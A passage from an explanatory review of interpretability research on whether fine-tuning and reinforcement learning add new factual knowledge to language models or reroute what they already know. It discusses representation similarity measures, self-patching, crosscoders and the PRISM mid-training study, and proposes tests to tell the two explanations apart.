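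In the runs with 10,000 facts, the researchers also tracked real places that the model already knew but were not in the training data. They measured drift at layer 14 as 1 minus the cosine similarity between a place's vector before and after training. Drift reached about 5% during the first pass through the data, while the model was learning the question format. It then stayed there if the towns in the training data had random identifiers, but rose to about 11% if they had name-like names. Accuracy on known facts fell by 2.1 points with random identifiers and 10.3 points with name-like names.

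Both sets of facts were equally new and the model learned both completely, so the extra drift reflects interference with old knowledge rather than the amount of new knowledge. A tester who looked only at familiar places could have mistaken a model that had learned 10,000 facts for one that had learned a question format. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning on synthetic facts caused minimal changes in the model's representations of old ones. But Kaplan and colleagues measured cosine similarity at one layer, not CKA, and they did not measure drift for the new towns, where it should be largest.

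### Reciting a fact and reasoning with it

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied what a model can do with a fact after learning it. They took facts from a biomedical and an academic database, turned each into a training question, and combined several facts into test questions that were not used in training.

A chaining question requires two steps. The model learns that IGFBP3 is a gene expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question is which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. An intersection question is about what two entities have in common. The model learns that the protein ALB carries the drugs acitretin and propiolactone, along with a distracting fact about a side effect of acitretin. The test question is which protein carries both drugs.

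These are real facts, so the researchers had to check that they were new to the models. Six base models with 1 to 8 billion weights answered only 3.8–6.0% of 1,000 training questions correctly. Dai and colleagues' conclusion that the models did not know the facts is too strong. Many genes are expressed in embryos, so a model could know about several and still not name the one in the database. The researchers also recorded only each model's most likely answer, which misses weakly stored knowledge. Most of the facts were probably new, but these experiments are less conclusive than those with invented towns.

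After training on 1,000 facts, the models recalled 97–100% of them but answered only 5–18% of the chaining questions. They answered 77–98% of the intersection questions, which they could often get right by repeating an answer from training. In Qwen2.5-3B, chaining accuracy stayed at 8–18% as the number of facts varied from 100 to 10,000.

Using a fact also took longer than recalling it. Qwen2.5-3B was trained in separate runs, each on the facts for a single question. When training changed only small added matrices, the model needed about 11 passes to recall the facts. It could answer the chaining question by the end of training in 32% of runs, and in the runs where its answer became reliable, it needed about 17 passes. Training all the weights reduced recall to 2.5 passes and reliable chaining to 4.6, and raised final chaining accuracy to 61%.

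#### Moving a representation between layers

To find out whether the missing answers were recoverable, Dai and colleagues developed self-patching, which moves a representation within one model:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a chaining question and save the vectors for the starting entity ("embryo" in the example) at one layer.
2. Run the same question again, but overwrite that entity's vectors at another layer with the saved ones.
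3. Let the model finish and check its answer.
4. Repeat for every pair of layers.

Self-patching uses vectors from the same model processing the same question, so unlike patching between two models, it can't bring in an answer from elsewhere. The table compares the effect of self-patching on biomedical chaining questions with the effects of asking the model to write out its reasoning and of patching in a vector from an unrelated question.

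| Model | No intervention | Written reasoning | Unrelated vector | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

Across all six models and both databases, self-patching multiplied chaining accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2.

These figures are upper bounds, because a question counts as recovered if any pair of layers produces the right answer, and Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers and therefore 1,296 pairs. The unrelated vector was inserted only into the layer it came from, which gave 36 attempts per question, so luck may explain more of the gain than this control suggests. Written reasoning was limited to one attempt, yet it came within 12 points of self-patching in the largest model.

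Comparing patches at different tokens provides a better control. Dai and colleagues took about 500 runs in which Qwen2.5-7B had memorised the facts but never answered the chaining question. Patching at the starting entity recovered 64% of the answers, compared with 14% at a random token. If they tried the same layer pairs at both positions, luck can't explain the difference.

The most useful vectors came from early or late layers and worked best when moved to middle layers. A late vector may help because the model has to identify IGFBP3 before it can look up the drug. If it identifies the gene only near the output, too few layers remain for the lookup. Moving the vector back to a middle layer lets the model use the later layers again.

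The information was often present before the model could use it unaided. When the models had just memorised the facts, moving a vector between layers fully restored the answer in 73% of the Llama-3.1-8B runs and 63% of the Qwen2.5-7B runs that eventually succeeded. Without this step, the models answered in only 12% and 5% of those runs. Dai and colleagues suggest that some runs never succeed because the training loss is too small to drive further changes once the model can recite the facts.

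#### Storage and routing in the same run

Storing a fact and routing it to where the model can use it are therefore separate steps, as weight grafting also suggested, and one training run can do both. In a typical successful run, Qwen2.5-3B acquires the facts in the first 11 passes. Its later success on the chaining question is often rerouting if we treat the model at that point as the base, because self-patching could already recover the answer. The same success depends on both acquisition and rerouting if we compare only the first and last models.

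Dai and colleagues used this result to design a training method, layer-wise representation self-distillation. While the model learns individual facts, an extra loss pulls the starting entity's vector at a middle layer m towards its vector at a later layer s:

L = L_answer + λ · mean of ‖h_m − h_s‖² / ‖h_s‖²

The mean is over the entity's tokens, and λ sets the weight of the extra loss. The method treats h_s as a fixed target when computing the gradient, so this loss changes only the layers up to m. Training includes no multi-step questions, and the trained model needs no patching.

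With λ = 1, chaining accuracy rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.2% to 15.7% in Llama-3.2-3B, while recall of individual facts stayed at about 98%. Accuracy improved in all 12 comparisons across four models and three random seeds, but remained far below what self-patching could recover. Applying the loss to the tokens just before the entity did not help.

The reason the method works is less clear. In pilot runs, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 gave 15.3% accuracy, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 gave 15.9%. The method may therefore help by making these layers more alike, not only by bringing late information forward.

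Dai and colleagues' method nearly eliminated the difference between the two chosen layers, even on chaining questions. They did not compute CKA, but a change this large could lower the CKA score between the base and specialised models at the middle layer, even though the specialised model recalls about as many facts as one trained normally.

### New cities on a learned map

Invented facts can also show where a model puts new information relative to what it already represents. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained six-layer models on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities. The questions came from seven tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The models saw a random code for each city but never its coordinates, yet a model trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities internally like a world map.

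Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the model on questions about them from one task at a time. Fine-tuning on angles made the model much better at using the new cities in every task, whereas after fine-tuning on distances it could use them only for distances. *Divergent Tasks Harm Integration Of New Entities Via Fine-Tuning*, an abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference, summarises this part of the work.

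CKA partly predicted these differences. Park had trained separate models from scratch on each task and computed CKA between their representations of the real cities. The more similar two tasks' representations were, the more fine-tuning on one tended to help with the other. Park describes the relationship as weak and correlational. With about 4,500 cities and 256 numbers per city, even unrelated representations would score at most about 0.05, so small-sample inflation is not a serious concern.

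In this experiment, Park used CKA to predict how fine-tuning would generalise, not to diagnose what it had changed. Park didn't compare the model before and after fine-tuning, and left the new cities out of the CKA calculation, so the result doesn't show whether CKA would have detected them.

The distance task also interfered with the others. Park fine-tuned the model on every pair of tasks and expected each result to match the better of the two results from training on either task alone. Pairs that included distance often did worse.

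To see why, Park trained a linear probe to read coordinates from 4,000 real cities and applied it to the new ones. The probe worked fairly well when fine-tuning had not included distances, but its errors were nearly ten times as large when it had. In a model trained on the new cities from the start, the probe was as accurate for them as for any others. Distance training therefore seems to have stored the new cities outside the shared map, where other tasks couldn't use them. A probe trained on old facts could miss new knowledge for the same reason.

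#### Changing the representation first

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) tested whether a model's pretrained representation affects how well fine-tuning generalises. They trained 278 models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each on a new angle task. The fine-tuning questions used cities either all from the Americas or all from elsewhere, and the test questions mixed the two. The models had similar losses before fine-tuning, but their best test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

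The researchers then used ordinary pre-training text to train two of the poor models to match a good model's layer-5 vectors. They continued training for this match during fine-tuning. Test accuracy rose to 27–28%, whereas training a poor model to copy the good model's outputs left it at about 7%.

The effect also appeared in a small language model, Pythia-160M, which learned individual facts about invented people, cities and countries. Yang and Park then asked two-step questions about people whose facts the model never had to combine in training. Accuracy was 22.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 40.3% when they also pulled a deep layer towards that of a better model. Pulling that layer towards the model's own original vectors gave only 25.6%. So even when the facts are new, how well a model uses them can depend on representations it formed beforehand.

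Among the 278 models, those whose weights changed more during fine-tuning tended to generalise worse (r = −0.40).

### Searching for features that training adds

A similarity score can't identify what a layer has gained, but a sparse autoencoder can offer candidates. This small network rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = α(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

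Each number in z measures how strongly one feature is active, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. There are many more features than numbers in h, but the function α and the training keep most features at zero for any one input. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

#### Graded mixtures of known and unknown facts

Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, used such features to study how learning new facts affects old knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on seven question sets of equal size. The share of facts unknown to the model ranged from 0% to 100% across the sets, judged by the method of Gekhman and colleagues. They looked for features at the middle layer whose activity consistently rose or fell with this share. They then steered the model trained only on unknown facts by adding or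 subtracting one feature's direction while the model answered other questions.

Llama answered 33.3% of these other questions correctly after training only on known facts and 17.8% after training only on unknown ones. The best single feature raised the lower score to 23.8%, recovering about two-fifths of the difference. For the top features in the three models, the model trained on known facts also got 72–87% of the recovered answers right.

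Dimakopoulos and colleagues conclude that some of the apparent forgetting is a loss of access rather than erasure, so learning new facts can make old ones harder to retrieve. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* reports that learning new facts disturbs attention to the key names in a question, which may explain how this happens.

But the best steering interventions pushed the features well past their earlier levels, so steering may compensate for the damage without reversing it. Many of the recovered answers were countries of origin, and some countries are much more common answers than others, so some of these recoveries may have been lucky guesses.

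#### Crosscoders and features that only look new

The autoencoders in that study used fixed dictionaries, so they couldn't add an entry for a feature that fine-tuning had created. A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models. Each feature has the same activity in both but a separate direction in each, d_base and d_specialised. Researchers then compare the lengths of the directions:

Δ = ½ · [1 + (‖d_specialised‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_specialised‖, ‖d_base‖)]

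A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. A value of 1 means the base model's direction has length zero, so the feature appears to exist only after fine-tuning.

Early crosscoders often misclassified shared features as new because they used an L1 penalty, which discourages long directions. Suppose a feature has activity 1 and contributes 2 to the specialised model's vector but only 0.4 to the base model's. If the crosscoder sets each length d to minimise (contribution − d)² + d, the best lengths are 1.5 and 0, which gives Δ = 1. The feature is therefore classified as new, even though training only amplified it fivefold, which is a simple case of rerouting.

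Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call this complete shrinkage in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents the same concept in the base model with other dictionary entries. In the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they found that most of the 3,176 features that appeared chat-only in an L1 crosscoder were not specific to the chat model. They saw similar effects in models fine-tuned for reasoning and medical knowledge.

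Their remedy, BatchTopK, keeps only the most active features in each batch and doesn't penalise length. Most of the chat-only features it found passed their checks. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, uses BatchTopK for the same reason. A tester can also check a supposedly new feature by measuring how much of the base model's activations it explains.

Even a feature that passes these checks doesn't prove that the model acquired new knowledge. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. Many of the features they found concerned chat behaviour, such as refusing a request, and 40% were mostly active on the markers that separate turns in a conversation. A model may also be able to learn a new fact without a new feature. It could learn that Bergadena is in Greece by connecting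 the name to a feature for Greece that it already has.

### The missing calibration

None of these studies reports CKA at every layer, before and after fine-tuning, for facts known to be new. Li and colleagues provide layer profiles, but only for ordinary tasks such as translation. We therefore don't know whether the score falls when a model learns 100 or 10,000 new facts, or by how much.

A tester could find out as follows:

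1. Invent 10,000 towns, half with name-like names and half with random identifiers. Assign each a random country, and check that the base model does no better than chance even with repeated sampling.
2. Train separate copies of the base model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of these facts, with the same number of training steps and several random seeds.
3. Train control copies on facts that the base model already recalls, to measure the effect of learning the format. Train others on facts that it recalls only with some prompts, as an example of rerouting.
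4. Save each model when it can first recite the facts and again when it can use them in two-step questions.
5. Compute debiased CKA at every layer, separately for new towns, known towns and unrelated text. Record the last token of the name and the last token of the question.
6. Find the smallest number of new facts that lowers the score clearly more than the controls do, allowing for variation between seeds.

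CKA could drop only slightly even when all the test inputs are new towns. Suppose learning their countries increases a layer's variance by 10%, spread evenly over 20 new directions, and the layer's effective dimension is 100. With enough inputs, CKA would be 1/√1.05, or about 0.98. If two control runs with different seeds differed by that much, the new facts would probably not be detectable in the layer profile. Mixing the new towns with familiar ones could make the new facts even harder to detect.

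The tester should include Procrustes distance and the other measures that complement CKA, because they may detect the new facts sooner. The comparison with rerouting is essential, because a measure that responds equally to new facts and rerouting can show that the model changed but not why.

The detection threshold would apply only to models, training methods and test inputs similar to those used to set it. A threshold set by training on short questions and answers may not hold for continued pre-training, so the tester should repeat the experiment with the facts embedded in ordinary documents.

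## A worked diagnosis: three models trained on mathematics, code and science

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained seven open models with 3 to 24 billion weights in two stages. They first trained each base model on about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code and science, mixed with general web text. They call this stage mid-training, but "domain training" is a plainer name. They then used reinforcement learning, with a program checking the answers. They looked inside three of the models, Granite-3.3, LLaMA-3.1 and Nemotron-H, which each have about eight billion weights. Nemotron-H replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a running summary.

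Each training stage needs its own diagnosis. The base for reinforcement learning is the domain-trained model, so anything domain training added counts as existing knowledge at that stage.

In IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power*, Runwal says of the two stages that "each does something the other cannot". This could mean that domain training adds knowledge and reinforcement learning redirects it.

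### Weights

For each weight matrix W, the researchers computed the size of the change relative to the original:

δ(W) = ‖W_new − W_old‖ / ‖W_old‖

In Granite, this came to 0.175 overall for domain training and 0.0003 for reinforcement learning. Domain training changed over 90% of the weights by at least 1% of their value, while reinforcement learning changed about 5% by that much. Domain training also changed the feed-forward blocks, which seem to store most facts, about twice as much as attention (0.329 against 0.175).

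Domain training therefore had ample room to store new facts. But the 580-fold difference between the stages is weak evidence of what the model learned in either one, because the training settings alone could produce it. Domain training ran for 25,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁷. Both used AdamW, an optimiser that typically moves each weight by about the learning rate or less per step. If the steps point in unrelated directions, the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, and we would expect a ratio of about 100 × √25 = 500. If they all point the same way, the ratio would be about 2,500.

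Other work also attributes the small number of changed weights to the training settings. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights stay the same in a single step of reinforcement learning, because most updates are too small to change a weight stored in 16 bits. They identify the learning rate as the main factor controlling how many weights change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate in *The Path Not Taken*, and most weights then showed a change.

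Nor does a small change rule out new knowledge, since 5% of eight billion weights is still 400 million.

Runwal and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base models. In Granite the change was about the same size (0.0004) and fell on the same kinds of matrices in similar proportions. They describe the two sets of changes as identical, but they compared only sizes and proportions, and changes of equal size can have different effects if their directions differ. Zhu and colleagues found that five reinforcement-learning runs from one model, with different data and methods, changed the same weights more often than chance would predict. The location of the changes may therefore depend more on the starting model than on what it learned.

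### CKA

For the CKA comparison, Runwal and colleagues ran each model on 200 Wikipedia articles, 200 general web texts and 200 school mathematics problems. They averaged each layer's vectors over all the tokens in a text and used the standard linear formula, without debiasing.

| Model | Lowest score across reinforcement learning | Lowest reported score across domain training |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 0.9997, on mathematics | About 0.6, at the last layer, on mathematics |
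| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.9996, on mathematics | About 0.71, at layer 29 of 32, on web text |
| Nemotron-H | 0.9993, on mathematics | About 0.41, at layer 48 of 52, on mathematics |

Reinforcement learning left the similarity scores above 0.998 at every layer, while the effect of domain training varied by model and by text. The largest changes were in the later layers of all three models, which fits either explanation.

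The small sample may have inflated the scores, since 200 inputs are few for layers 4,096 wide. The researchers recomputed the scores on random subsets of 100 texts, and the results barely varied. This shows that the scores are stable, but it doesn't rule out inflation, because smaller samples inflate the scores even more.

However, inflation can't explain scores this close to 1. In the worst case, it shrinks the gap between the score and 1 by a factor of about 21, so Nemotron-H's gap of 0.0007 would really be 0.015 and its corrected score about 0.985. The correction could lower the domain-training scores more, because their gaps are much larger.

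A more serious problem is that the result was predictable from the weights. Changing the weights by 0.03% usually alters a layer's output only slightly, and when that change is small, the drop in the CKA score is proportional to its square. The high scores are therefore not independent evidence that reinforcement learning preserved what the model knew. They also don't rule out new features. In the four-prompt example, a score of 0.9993 is compatible with a new feature that has almost 4% of the old one's variance.

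The choice of texts matters too. None of the three sets consisted of science questions or code, although science scores rose most during reinforcement learning. The models also only read these texts, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself. *What Broke & Why* reports how token probabilities in mathematics solutions written by a model changed after reinforcement learning. Just 5% of the tokens accounted for half the total change, mostly where the model had been unsure what to write next. An average over the tokens of a fixed question could easily miss such changes.

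The CKA results show that reinforcement learning kept the broad arrangement of these texts intact, but not whether the models learned anything new from it.

### Scores and unsolved problems

Granite's average over six benchmarks rose from 11.2 to 29.5 with domain training, then to 41.8 with reinforcement learning. This average gives the single science test a third of the weight. When all six tests count equally, reinforcement learning raises the score from 32.8 to 41.6. In the conference version, Runwal and colleagues report gains from reinforcement learning of about 17–20 points in science and 3–8 in code and mathematics.

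The study's clearest evidence of rerouting comes from the best Granite run. Its reinforcement learning used only mathematics and code problems, yet its science score rose from 29.1% to 52.9%. Adding science problems to that stage gave 51.5%, which is no better. Training without science problems can hardly have taught the model much science, so it must have improved how the model used what it knew or how it presented its answers.

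Part of the gain probably comes from how the model presents its answers. The science test, GPQA-Diamond, has four options per question, so 29.1% is barely above guessing. In one published example, a multiple-choice question about dead zones in lakes and seas, the domain-trained Granite added options of its own, gave the right answer in passing, and then repeated the whole question until it ran out of tokens. The reinforcement-learning stage penalised repetition and failure to stop, and the resulting model answered the same question correctly in 811 tokens.

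Mathematics scores also depend heavily on how the test is run. The researchers tested the models twice on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems. One test used 200 of the 500 problems, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and a limit of 7,680 tokens. The other was the standard benchmark, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Token limit | Base | After domain training | After reinforcement learning |
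|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 7,680 | 16.9% | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Granite-3.3 | 32,000 | 26.1% | 81.1% | 84.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 7,680 | 2.6% | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 32,000 | 6.5% | 73.5% | 77.2% |
| Nemotron-H | 7,680 | 66.6% | 61.6% | 83.0% |
| Nemotron-H | 32,000 | 49.5% | 76.6% | 84.5% |

Reinforcement learning raised LLaMA's score by 21.5 points under the tight limit but only 3.7 under the loose one, so much of the larger gain may come from finishing within the limit. Domain training lowered Nemotron-H's score by five points in one test and raised it by 27 in the other. The base model could already solve two-thirds of the problems in the first test, so the standard benchmark understated its ability.

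Runwal and colleagues also tracked code problems that the domain-trained Granite had failed in all 16 attempts. Its pass rate on them rose steadily during reinforcement learning, and they infer that the model acquired new strategies. But 16 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 17%, so sampling again without training would probably have produced some successes. The problems were also part of the training data, so the model could have built on its first lucky solutions.

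The 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a cleaner test of generalisation because it was published after training ended. Granite's score on it rose from about 33% to 37% during reinforcement learning, so the model had not just memorised its training problems. However, the domain-trained model might have solved the same AIME problems with more attempts.

### Reinforcement learning without domain training

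The same reinforcement learning achieved far less on base models. According to the researchers' project page, the base Granite stayed below 1.5% on AIME 2024 and below 0.6% on AIME 2025, compared with about 41% and 32% when domain training came first.

This shows that domain training mattered, but not that it added knowledge. The base Granite model answered the 2024 problems correctly in 0.46% of its attempts. If it were equally likely to solve each problem, a group of 16 attempts would contain a correct one only 7% of the time, so reinforcement learning would rarely have anything to reward. Domain training could have solved this just by making correct solutions more frequent.

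Granite's answers also grew from a median of 120 tokens to 2,254 with domain training. In one example, the task is to find the number of cars at a dealership, given some percentages of hybrids. The base model quickly answers 360, the number of hybrids, while the domain-trained model reasons its way to the correct answer, 600. It needed only more careful use of simple arithmetic, not a new fact.

This fits Liu and colleagues' view that mid-training provides a better starting point. In their experiments, the gains were largest where the specialised text resembled the later training data more closely than ordinary web text did. They measured this resemblance by token frequencies alone, and in their smallest models it correlated strongly with the gains (r = 0.87). The correlation is consistent with a model getting used to a kind of text, but text with similar words may also contain relevant facts.

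### What the science data added

The best evidence that training added knowledge comes from comparing domain training with and without science data. In Granite, the weights changed by almost the same amount, 0.175 with science and 0.177 without. The two changes had a cosine similarity of 0.52, so the resulting models were about as far from each other as from the base model. In Nemotron-H, the cosine similarity was 0.62.

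Runwal and colleagues attribute the later gap in science scores to this difference in direction. But they did not train twice on the same data with different seeds, so we don't know how far apart two such runs would be.

The scores are more informative. This table shows average mathematics scores and the science score before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code:

| Model and domain training | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Science before | Science after |
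|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3, without science | 45.0 | 53.2 | 19.0 | 35.5 |
| Granite-3.3, with science | 48.8 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 52.9 |
| Mistral-7B, without science | 29.3 | 48.6 | 16.0 | 29.1 |
| Mistral-7B, with science | 41.3 | 48.3 | 24.1 | 40.9 |

The science data raised Mistral's mathematics score by 12 points, so it did more than teach science facts. Reinforcement learning then removed that advantage, which suggests that it could supply the same general skill without the science data. The advantage in science remained. Even when reinforcement learning included science problems, the Granite model without science data reached only 35.7%. The science data therefore seems to have added something that reinforcement learning could not, and scientific knowledge is an obvious candidate.

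One result casts doubt on this explanation for Granite. According to the paper's text, reinforcement learning on the base Granite, without any domain training, ended about five points lower in science than the full procedure. That would put it at about 46%, well above the 35.7% of the model that had first trained on mathematics and code. If so, the base model already had most of the knowledge it needed, training on mathematics and code made that knowledge harder to use, and the science data mainly kept that from happening.

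However, the project page describes the base model's science gains from reinforcement learning as minimal, which doesn't fit a rise from 22.6% to 46%. The diagnosis for Granite depends on which account is right. For LLaMA and Mistral, reinforcement learning on the base model lowered the science score, so it remains more plausible that they acquired knowledge during domain training.

### Does the simple division hold?

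The study doesn't establish that domain training adds knowledge and reinforcement learning redirects it, though this is a reasonable hypothesis. The claim about reinforcement learning has better support, mainly because science scores rose after reinforcement learning that included no science problems. It is less certain for mathematics and code, where the models trained directly on the tested subjects. The claim about domain training rests largely on the science comparison. Domain training clearly also changed how the models reason and answer, so it probably both added knowledge and redirected it, in proportions that differ by model.

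### Tests that could decide it

Runwal and colleagues mixed the weights of successive models in varying proportions, and Granite's mathematics score rose along the path from base to final model. But this changed all the weights together, so it doesn't isolate a cause as grafting or patching could. The following tests would separate the explanations better:

| Stage and test | Favours new knowledge | Favours rerouting |
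|---|---|---|
| Domain training: give the base model solved examples, a long token limit and many attempts | Its scores stay far below the domain-trained model's | It solves most of the same problems |
| Domain training: ask about individual science facts, half of them absent from the training data | Only the facts in the data improve | Both halves improve equally |
| Reinforcement learning: make several hundred fresh attempts at each unsolved problem beforehand | Many problems stay unsolved that the final model solves reliably | Most problems have at least one sound solution |
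| Reinforcement learning: let the final model choose a few tokens in the domain-trained model's answers | The answers stay wrong | Most of the gain appears |

The first test should be run before the others because it needs no training. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) show how to do it in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*. They found that reasoning models recalled more facts than ordinary instruction-tuned versions, but that prompts guiding the ordinary versions step by step to the right area of knowledge recovered most of the difference in five model families. The ordinary versions therefore already had much of the knowledge they had failed to recall.

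The two kinds of model also represented facts similarly but questions differently. A new CKA comparison should therefore include plain statements, science questions and solutions the models have written. It should also use the debiased formula and compare the base model before and after reinforcement learning alone. If that score is also above 0.998, the high score after domain training can't explain why reinforcement learning worked after domain training, because reinforcement learning alone achieved little.

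*Sparse but Critical* (2026) describes the token-swapping test in the last row and its reverse, where the earlier model chooses a few tokens in the trained model's answers. The tester should check that the inserted tokens don't contain the answer or a missing fact. If inserting a word such as "therefore" or "instead" is enough for the earlier model to answer correctly, it must have been able to do the rest itself.

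Finally, a tester could add the weight change from reinforcement learning to the base model. A large gain in science would mean that the change works on knowledge the base model already had. No gain would mean that the change depends on something from domain training, which could be either scientific facts or the habit of reasoning at length. To help tell which, the tester could add the same change to a model that has learned only to write out its reasoning, from examples without any science.
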